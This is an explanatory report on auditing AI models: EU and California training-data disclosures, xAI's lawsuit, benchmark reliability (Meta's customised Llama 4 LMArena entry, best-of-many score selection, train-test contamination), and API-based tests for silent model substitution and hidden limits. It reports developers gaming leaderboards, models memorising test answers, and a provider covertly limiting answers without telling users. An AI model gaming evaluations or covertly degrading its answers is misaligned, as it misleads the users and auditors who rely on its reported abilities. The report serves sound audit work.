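The dates of the summaries that followed support that suspicion. Anthropic dated its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 to 23 July. OpenAI last updated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) on 29 July and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) on 30 July, three days before enforcement began.

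The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, continued to search for public summaries and grade them. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports typical grades of C for transparency and between C– and D for usefulness. No developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template has a field for them. Most named Common Crawl, a web archive published in dated editions, without saying which edition they had used. An auditor who knew the edition could look up the pages in it.

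Vague wording made other answers hard to use. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it did so for that model. Google published a single document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate ones that revealed differences between models. The lab also had trouble finding the documents. OpenAI linked its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act, away from the rest of its model documentation.

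Version control is also weak. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) assesses a summary that OpenAI had last updated on 26 June. OpenAI's file dated 29 July is still labelled "v1", so an auditor could learn what had changed only by comparing it with a saved copy of the June text.

The AI Accountability Lab has since expanded its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, to 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. Only 11 earned better than a C+ for usefulness, and Adobe is the only large company with a summary among them. All 17 graded summaries from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got a D+. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent now have them too.

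The tracker also lists 46 models that apparently need a summary but lack one. Four are IBM Granite models and two are from Writer, even though these companies came first and second in the transparency index. The lab calls this list preliminary, and it seems to contain mistakes. Writer's Palmyra X5 was already the company's flagship in May 2025, so its summary is not due until August 2027 unless the model reached the EU later.

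In late August 2026 the Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reported that one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that the Commission did not name them.

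### A detailed summary and a thin one

The makers of Apertus have continued to publish relatively detailed summaries. For version 1.5, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) names datasets for particular fields, such as Multi-Legal-Pile for law and MedTrinity for medicine. It used only data with permissive licences and removed personal information and pages from websites whose owners later opted out of AI crawling. For the original Apertus, the developers also released the training data itself, according to the OSAI Index, a catalogue of open-source AI.

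OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and fills in nearly every field, but it names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and does not specify the edition. OpenAI gives categories such as technical repositories, government resources and "general-interest sites" instead of a list of domains. It puts text, images, audio and video all in the highest size band. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* found that xAI's Grok 4.5 is also in the highest band for all four, so an auditor cannot use the bands to tell the two models apart.

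| Audit question | Apertus | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Which public datasets did the developer use? | Several named | One named, without its edition |
| Did it take text from a particular website? | Searchable in the released data; no details of crawling for version 1.5 | No answer |
| Did it honour opt-outs made after collection? | Yes, by its own account | No clear answer |
| Are a benchmark's questions in the data? | Searchable in the released data | No answer |
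| Are old hiring decisions in the data? | Searchable in the released data | No answer |

For most of these questions, an auditor of Apertus relies on the released data rather than the summary. A detailed summary helps mainly by identifying what to download. Without the data, an auditor could not tell from even the best-graded summary whether a benchmark question or a hiring record was in the training data.

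Some of OpenAI's answers are incomplete. It names GPTBot as its crawler and says it collected data from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but OpenAI was founded in 2015. The earliest pages presumably came from someone else's crawl, which OpenAI does not identify. When asked whether it had commercially licensed data from rightsholders, OpenAI ticked neither "yes" nor "no". It added a box for "other" and described "broad partnerships".

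On user data, OpenAI ticked "no" for interactions with the AI model and "yes" for its other products, which it said include ChatGPT and Codex. It probably took "the AI model" to mean GPT-6 Astra, which the public could not yet use. A reader who stopped at the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained on anyone's conversations. ChatGPT users can learn from the summary that OpenAI may have used their chats, subject to their privacy settings, but not whether it did.

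Auditors should also be cautious with the Apertus grades. The tracker gives version 1.5 a B+ and an A+, but the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* gives the same model a C and a C+. There, the lab notes that the developers declared using crawlers but gave no further details. The lab evidently revised its view of the model, and such a large change suggests that small differences in grade don't mean much.

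### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to the public in California to post a "high-level summary" of the training datasets on their websites. The summary must address twelve topics, according to a court's description of the law quoted in Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports that these topics include the sources of the data, the period of collection, and whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information.

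For a large model trained on web pages, the answer to those last two questions is almost certainly yes, and an auditor could have guessed that without the disclosure. Unlike the EU, California does not require a list of domains or set a 3 per cent threshold, so companies have more freedom to decide how specific to be. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies already working to comply. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considered the law modest and noted in January that the state had not yet enforced it.

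xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint that the law is a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argued that its choice and use of datasets are valuable because competitors don't know them, and that forced disclosure takes its property in breach of the Fifth Amendment. It also argued that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment.

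On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026) and had not shown that it was likely to win. The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and in May called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). CAIDP expected the appeals court's opinion later in 2026.

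The Knight Institute, which usually defends free speech against the government, argued in a brief supporting California that states should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups joined another brief supporting the law (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, *xAI LLC v. Bonta*, 2026).

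### Trade secrets and lawsuits as reasons for secrecy

CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming trade-secret protection for personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from other people. The objection is fair for the works themselves, but a company's selection from public material can be a legitimate secret, just as a list of good customers can be valuable even if every name on it is in the phone book. Whether publication would expose such a secret depends on how much the developer has to reveal.

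xAI's conduct in Europe bears on this. While fighting California's law, it published an EU summary for Grok 4.5, for which the AI Accountability Lab gave it a C on both measures. It is hard to argue that any high-level summary destroys a company's secrets after publishing one. xAI could reply that its EU summary was harmless because it contained so little, but the same reply would work for a California summary of similar detail.

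A list of crawled domains is a harder case because it would be the most useful part of an EU summary to a publisher, but competitors could also learn something from it. The Commission weighed this when it wrote the template. It required the domains but not the exact mix of sources or the way a developer selects and filters its data, which are probably worth more to a rival. Developers that replace the list with broad categories are in effect reopening a compromise that already favoured them. They may also worry about data poisoning, as Google does.

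Avoiding lawsuits may be the stronger motive. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the AI Accountability Lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. It also found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. These omissions do not prove that the developers used those sources, but a developer that names a source gives claimants evidence of copying that they would otherwise have to find themselves.

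This caution makes sense from a legal adviser's point of view. But one stated purpose of the summary under the AI Act is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so greater exposure to well-founded claims is an intended effect of the law.

The Commission has since asked for views on changes that would discourage vague disclosure. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) lists the options in the consultation, which closed on 3 November. They include duties to keep records, independent audits, and a rebuttable presumption of use, under which a court would assume that a developer had used a work unless the developer showed otherwise. The Commission says these are not necessarily the options it prefers. Records good enough to rebut the presumption would also be good enough for an auditor to search, even if the developer never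 published them.

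## Benchmark scores: Meta's Llama 4 and the LMArena ranking

The small firm behind the hiring assistant will probably compare benchmark scores when it chooses a model, and an auditor may later have to judge whether those scores were good evidence. In April 2025, a firm that chose Meta's Llama 4 for its LMArena ranking could have downloaded a different model from the one that was ranked.

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Meta promoted Maverick in its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), by citing "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", a website that ranks models by users' votes. The score was near the top of the ranking. Two bullet points later, Meta invited readers to download Maverick without saying that voters had rated a different version.

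Users soon questioned the result. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head contests with other models and said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder (2025), the contests showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis. LMArena then tested the version that Meta had actually released, and it came 32nd. That version still did fairly well on an index that combines many benchmarks, where Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release.

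Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions, and Meta vice-president Ahmad Al-Dahle denied that the company had trained on test questions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized versions. But LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, had limited the public ranking to models that third parties could use, and Meta had not released this customized version.

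Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* adds that LeCun had almost no involvement in the Llama models after the first one, so his account may not be first-hand.

### How votes become a score

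*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how voting works on LMArena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from "Model A" and "Model B", and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site chooses the two models and hides their names until after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the voter.

The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports and games. Each AI model *i* has a positive strength π*ᵢ*, and the probability that it beats model *j* is π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A 50-point lead means winning about 57 per cent of the time.

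With this method, the site can compare models that were never paired directly, as long as they are linked through other opponents and the votes are a fair sample. But a few votes can reverse a small lead. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003 per cent of the total, changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, a visitor had preferred a much weaker model's answer.

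Outsiders could see the public scores, their margins of error and a sample of the votes, but not how many anonymous versions a company had tried, what those versions had scored, or whether the ranked version was the one customers would get. Anyone could download the released version of Maverick, but without the experimental version's weights, they could compare only the two versions' answers.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

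About three weeks after the Llama 4 release, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a much broader study of the site. It drew on about 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 companies and labs between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes in the ranking, which they disclose. They started the study after noticing that one of Cohere's open models seemed to get fewer battles than closed models did.

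"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted private tests on LMArena using about 5,800 battles, or head-to-head model comparisons, collected from the site between January and March 2025. It found 27 anonymous model versions from Meta, all tested in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's separate ranking for questions about images. It found 10 from Google and none from academic labs. A company could test many versions, publish the best one's score and withdraw the rest.

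Companies also get useful data from battles, because each contains a real user's question. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of this data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. The site showed some companies' models far more often than other companies' models. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model appeared in as many as 34 per cent of battles, compared with 3.3 per cent for the small developer Reka. The site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but listed only 47 as retired.

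The researchers then tested the effect of the data by training three versions of a small Cohere model, with 0, 30 and 70 per cent of the training examples taken from the site. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the site's users, the three versions beat a Llama model of similar size 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of the time. Their scores on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. Training on the site's data apparently made the model better at answering the kind of question that visitors ask, but not better overall.

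LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the experiment did not show a gain in the real ranking, because an AI model had judged the ArenaHard answers. This is a fair limit on the result, but ArenaHard is LMArena's own test, and its results correlate closely with human votes.

### The best of 27 scores

A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score gains an advantage even if the versions are equally good. Every score contains some random error because it depends on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked, and the highest of many scores is usually one with a large error in the company's favour.

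Suppose 27 versions have the same true score, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Any one version has a 2.28 per cent chance of scoring at least 2σ too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46 per cent. On average, the highest score is 2.0σ above the true score.

The size of this gain in points depends on σ. Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins were about ±21 points. If these are the usual 95 per cent margins, σ is about 11 and the best of 27 would gain about 21 points. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The highest of 50 scores is 2.25σ too high on average, so this estimate would make σ about 5 and the gain from 27 tests about 10 points. Either gain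 is modest, equivalent to winning 51 to 53 per cent of the time instead of half.

Singh and colleagues' simulation gave a larger benefit, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 50 points from 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points from 10 in another. LMArena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Gains that large require versions that really differ, as Meta's presumably did. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097.

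LMArena considers this kind of gain legitimate because the company has found its better model. That argument is weaker if voters also reward style, as the Maverick battles suggest they do. Luck alone probably can't explain Maverick's fall to 32nd. Only four models separated Cohere's identical entries, so an error of 20 points would normally lower a model by only a few places.

The same effect occurs on ordinary benchmarks. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated two equally good systems, one of which had more versions tested and only its best result reported. With 50 versions, its score was 4 percentage points too high and it came out ahead 94 per cent of the time. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that seven of 13 increases in the leading score were smaller than the estimated inflation from selecting the highest score. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't prevent this, because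 the error comes from the limited number of questions.

### LMArena's defence and its new rules

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025. It also said that open models' share was 40.9 per cent, not the 8.8 per cent it attributed to its critics. Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6 per cent, which is close to LMArena's own figure.

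It also argued that selection bias disappears as new votes come in. This is true of bias that comes from random error, but buyers and journalists pay most attention to a score in the week of the launch, when there are few new votes.

LMArena has since changed several rules. In September 2025 the site, now called Arena, began marking a score as "preliminary" if the company had tested the model anonymously before release. The mark stays until the model has enough fresh votes (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Under the site's earlier policy (LMArena, 2025), higher-scoring models still appeared in more battles, but by April 2026 it typically gave all public models an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments.

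To address the Maverick problem, Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also requires a company that wants a score shortly before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The April policy let companies choose a system prompt for the test, an option that a later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer mentions.

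Companies can still test several versions of a model anonymously and withdraw them, and Arena gives the results only to the company concerned. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Outsiders still can't work out how much of a new top-ranked model's lead is luck, because they don't know how many versions the company tested.

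### Train-test overlap

A score can also mislead even when a company tests a model only once and releases that same version, because the model may have been trained on some of the questions. Suppose it gets 60 per cent of new questions right and 95 per cent of those it was trained on. If a fifth of the test was in its training data, it will score 67 per cent (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95). To correct the score, an auditor needs to know how much of the test was in the training data and how the model did on those questions and on the rest.

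*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman et al., 2024) describes how training data comes to overlap with test data. Developers collect web pages that contain published tests, or pages that someone later uses to write a test. They may also store and train on the questions that evaluators send through an API. In one case, OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on Codeforces programming problems and said there was no contamination. An outsider then found that the model solved all of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

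Zhang and colleagues checked the main models of 30 developers that had published results on public tests. Only nine developers provided enough information about overlap between their training data and the tests. Four had released their training data, so anyone could measure the overlap, and five had published figures and a method, or had removed test questions before training. Three more supplied information after the researchers contacted them. The standard was lenient, since the researchers didn't judge the quality of the methods, and GPT-4 met it despite the Codeforces result. OpenAI and Meta met this standard in 2024, but neither earned the transparency index's stricter point for overlap in 2025.

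Without the training data, outsiders have to look for signs in the model's output that it memorized the test questions. They can give it the beginning of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word, or whether it assigns a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a shuffled one. A developer can defeat some of these checks by training the model not to repeat its data, and others need word probabilities that many APIs don't provide. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls such methods "noisy and contested".

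Searching the web for test questions also misses a lot of contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) probed models and found signs of memorization on 55.9 per cent of MMLU's science and mathematics questions, about 38 percentage points above the estimate from a web search. Even a developer with full access can undercount contamination. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, online discussions and AI-generated variants of a question may remain after a developer deletes exact copies.

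### Evidence from coding tests

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs in public software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers stop using it to measure frontier models. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. OpenAI also reviewed the 27.6 per cent of tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. It found that models that had seen a task in training were more likely to pass it, because they knew details that the description left out.

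*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gave models only a task's identifier and a few fragments of its description. Every model showed signs of leakage on more than 65 per cent of tasks. That figure includes cases where the model only named the right file, which is weak evidence of leakage because the projects are so well known. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models recalled file paths up to 76 per cent of the time for files in the benchmark and up to 53 per cent for files outside it. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, every model recalled the fix itself or details of the hidden tests on more than 18 per cent of tasks, which is stronger evidence.

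*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the problem has worsened. When the requirements or starting code of 89 coding tasks were altered, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8 to 68.0. The drops may only mean that the altered tasks are harder, but the paper also found that some models, before any fine-tuning, reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt.

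The extent of this problem varies between tests. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared leading models' successful answers on its own test-writing tasks with the reference answers and found that they typically shared about 10 per cent of the added lines, far less than copying would produce. It also notes that Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorization in Claude Opus 4.7 and left the flagged tasks out of its headline scores. A developer can therefore address overlap without publishing its training data, but an auditor would need the list of excluded tasks to check the result.

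### What an auditor would need to repeat a score

Even without overlap, an outsider who reruns a test may get a different score from the one the company published. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 and got a much lower score than OpenAI had, because the two had set up the test differently. OpenAI's set-up may have been defensible, but readers couldn't fairly compare its score with other companies' scores. The transparency index found that few companies publish the code and prompts that outsiders need to set up the tests the same way.

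| What the developer would disclose | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| The exact version tested, and whether customers get the same one | Whether the score belongs to the released model |
| The edition of the test and any questions left out | Whether a rerun uses the same questions |
| Prompts, settings and tools, including web access | Whether the conditions match, and whether the model could look up answers |
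| The number of attempts at each question, and how the developer chose among them | Whether the score reflects one try or the best of several |
| The grading code and the model's full answers | Whether the grading was correct, without rerunning the test |
| Every version tested, with its score and margin of error | How much the developer gained by choosing the best |
| The overlap for each test, the method, and separate scores for seen and unseen questions | How much of the score may come from memory |

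An auditor who has the version, questions, conditions, number of attempts and grading code can reproduce the published score, within random variation. The auditor also needs the list of tested versions and the overlap figures to judge how well the model would do on new questions.

An auditor can't reproduce an Arena score by rerunning the test, because the same visitors won't return with the same questions. The auditor would have to recalculate the score from the original votes. Arena has published its ranking code and says anyone can audit the leaderboard with its public data, but it releases only a fraction of the votes.

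## Testing a commercial model through its public interface

Few auditors will see a developer's test logs, but almost anyone can open an account and send questions to its model. An auditor of the hiring assistant could sign up for the API of the underlying model and submit thousands of paired résumés. The developer doesn't have to agree to the test or know about it, so it can't choose the auditor or prepare. But the auditor has to trust the developer about which model is answering, can't see everything that shapes the answers, and may be breaking the terms of use.

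### How many queries a comparison takes

Suppose the developer says that the new version of its model misreads 1 per cent of résumés and the old version misread 2 per cent. An auditor who wants to check this will accept a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80 per cent chance of finding a real one (the power). The usual formula for the number of queries to each version is

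n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5 per cent and 80 per cent. With rates of 1 and 2 per cent, n is about 2,300. The auditor would expect to see about 23 errors from the new version and 46 from the old one.

This calculation assumes that each version stays the same throughout the test. If the provider switched the new version's users back to the old model halfway through, the new version would appear to make errors 1.5 per cent of the time. The chance of finding a difference would fall from 80 per cent to about 25 per cent, and the auditor would need about 10,800 queries per version to bring it back to 80 per cent. An auditor who did not know about the switch might wrongly conclude that the developer had exaggerated the improvement.

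An auditor can check whether the model has changed during the test by repeating a fixed set of prompts and comparing the answers. But a model's answers vary even when the model stays the same.

### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this problem. A language model usually picks each word at random according to probabilities it has computed, so two answers to one prompt will differ even if the same model wrote both. The test therefore compares sets of answers:

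1. The auditor chooses some prompts. In their main set, Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. The auditor collects about ten answers per prompt from the API and as many from a reference copy of the model, using the same settings.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same character. This gives an average agreement among the reference answers, another among the API's answers, and a third between the two sets. The distance is the first plus the second, minus twice the third.
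4. The auditor shuffles the answers into two new sets at random and recalculates the distance, many times over. If very few of the shuffled distances are as large as the real one, the difference is probably not due to chance.

For example, reference answers might match one another at an average of 10 per cent of positions, and the API's answers might match one another at 12 per cent. If reference answers match API answers at 9 per cent, the distance is 0.10 + 0.12 − (2 × 0.09), or 0.04. If the same model had produced both sets, the three averages would be roughly equal and the distance would be close to zero.

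In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints run by nine companies. Each endpoint was one company's service for one of four Llama models. Meta had published the models' weights, so the researchers could run their own reference copies. They ran these at two levels of numerical precision and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both.

The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. At the 1 per cent significance level, chance alone would produce fewer than one flag on average. The outputs of Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. No single test cost more than 93 cents.

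An endpoint may be flagged because the company reduced the model's precision to save money, added a hidden watermark to the text or implemented a setting incorrectly, so a flag does not prove cheating. A large distance does not necessarily mean worse answers either, because distance was only moderately correlated with differences in accuracy on coding problems. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all its endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this connection and say that no provider saw the results before publication. They also released their code, so others can repeat the test.

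The hiring firm may well use a closed model such as Claude or GPT, for which outsiders have no reference copy. An auditor can still compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones to find out whether the service has changed, but this can't establish whether the first answers came from the advertised model.

### When only some requests go to another model

A provider that wants to cut costs can replace the model for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a compressed version of it. When a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version, model equality testing did no better than chance at detecting the mixture. They also point out that a dishonest provider could recognize familiar benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

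They examined several other ways to check a model's identity, and each had a serious weakness.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model what it is | An account | It gives its family name at best, and a hidden instruction can make it give another |
| Rerunning a benchmark | Published scores | Compressed versions often score about the same |
| Training a classifier to recognize the model's style | Samples from each candidate model | It cannot tell a model from its compressed version |
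| Comparing the probabilities of words | A reference copy, and an API that returns probabilities | Some APIs, including Anthropic's in March 2025, return none |
| Hardware attestation | The provider's cooperation | The provider has to install it and publish something to check against |

Hardware attestation offers the strongest guarantee of the five. A secure area of the processor gives the user evidence of which code and weights are running, so the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. In a trial by Cai and colleagues on a small Llama model, attestation reduced throughput by less than 3 per cent when the server handled 64 requests at once. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of a closed model's weights without publishing the weights, letting an auditor confirm that the same model had answered throughout a test.

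Researchers have since improved the tests that need no cooperation. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for the different settings that honest providers use to run the same model, such as the "temperature", which controls how random the wording is, or an added standard system prompt. These settings tend to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. The method corrects for the overall shift and then counts the answers that still look unlikely.

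With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints less than 7 per cent of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 trials. A version of model equality testing adapted to tolerate the same range of honest settings detected no substitutions in the trials where the researchers compared the two methods.

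The new method still couldn't detect a 10 per cent substitution when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. It also requires the advertised model's weights, so external auditors can't use it on closed models.

*AgentProv* (2026) identifies models by the tools they choose in test situations instead of by their wording. It distinguished the models in all 630 pairs it compared, but it too needs a trusted reference.

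Substitution seems to be a particular problem among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs" that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. Many of those researchers work in places such as China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services.

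Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through the official API and about 37 per cent through each of the three resellers. The identity check is probabilistic, and a low score can have other causes, but an auditor using one of these services could easily have published findings about the wrong model. Auditors can avoid resellers by buying access directly from the developer, but the developer can still change the model.

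### Faults and switches at the developers

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse, and they were right. But such complaints are weak evidence. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* describes a study by Chen, Zhu and Zheng in which voters in blind comparisons became steadily more dissatisfied with models that hadn't changed.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word.

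Anthropic's own evaluations did not reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. An outside auditor would have been even less likely to detect the problem at first, when 0.8 per cent of requests went to the wrong server. An auditor who sent 200 requests would have expected only one or two to go there. A user whose request went to the wrong server was also likely to have follow-up questions sent to the same server, so two auditors running the same test could have got quite different results.

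Anthropic also wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't verify this from the API, which matters because Brundage and colleagues report that some providers have reduced quality for these reasons.

Developers also switch models on purpose. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that sent individual messages in ChatGPT conversations to another model when the topic was sensitive or emotional. OpenAI's Nick Turley said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (quoted in Willison, 2025), but The Decoder reported that it did not notify them otherwise. An auditor testing how ChatGPT responds to a distressed user could have recorded several models' answers under one name.

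OpenAI later handled a similar switch more openly. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, some suspicious requests for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex go to the less capable GPT-5.2, and customers' API logs show which model responded. An auditor can then exclude GPT-5.2's answers or analyse them separately.

In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 said that the company would limit the model's usefulness for developing advanced AI models without telling users when it did so. According to the card, as quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would use methods such as altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or applying a small amount of fine-tuning, rather than handing the request to another model.

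Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, which would hardly alter an average score. But an auditor measuring how much Fable 5 could help someone build a competing model would have sent the requests that triggered it, and so underestimated the model's ability.

Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible (Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*). Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that companies should take guarantees about what they serve as seriously as their published rules for how models should behave. Auditors could learn from the system card that the limits existed, but they couldn't have identified which answers were affected.

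### Hidden prompts, filters and reasoning

Even when the right model answers, the company's instructions and settings affect the result. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding product, telling the model to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, and one showed a 3 per cent drop in performance. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

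Two earlier changes had also made Claude Code worse. In March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. Later that month, a bug made Claude Code repeatedly delete the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. None of the three changes affected the API, so an auditor who tested the same model there would have found nothing wrong. An auditor who tested Claude Code would have found a problem but could not have told whether the model, its instructions or its settings had caused it.

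The hiring assistant presents the same difficulty. An auditor can test the model through the developer's API, but without the small firm's system prompt. Using an account on the assistant, the auditor can test the whole product but can't separate its parts. It is best to do both and compare the results. If men and women get different scores from the assistant but not from the bare model, the firm's prompt or software is the likely cause, though the auditor would need to see them to be sure.

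Filters may respond to the account as well as the question. OpenAI described its early checks on GPT-5.3-Codex as mostly "account-level" and said it planned to check individual requests instead. Under account-level checks, if an auditor began by asking for help with hacking, OpenAI might also move later, harmless questions to the weaker model. Using a separate account for each kind of test would reduce this risk, if the company's terms allow it.

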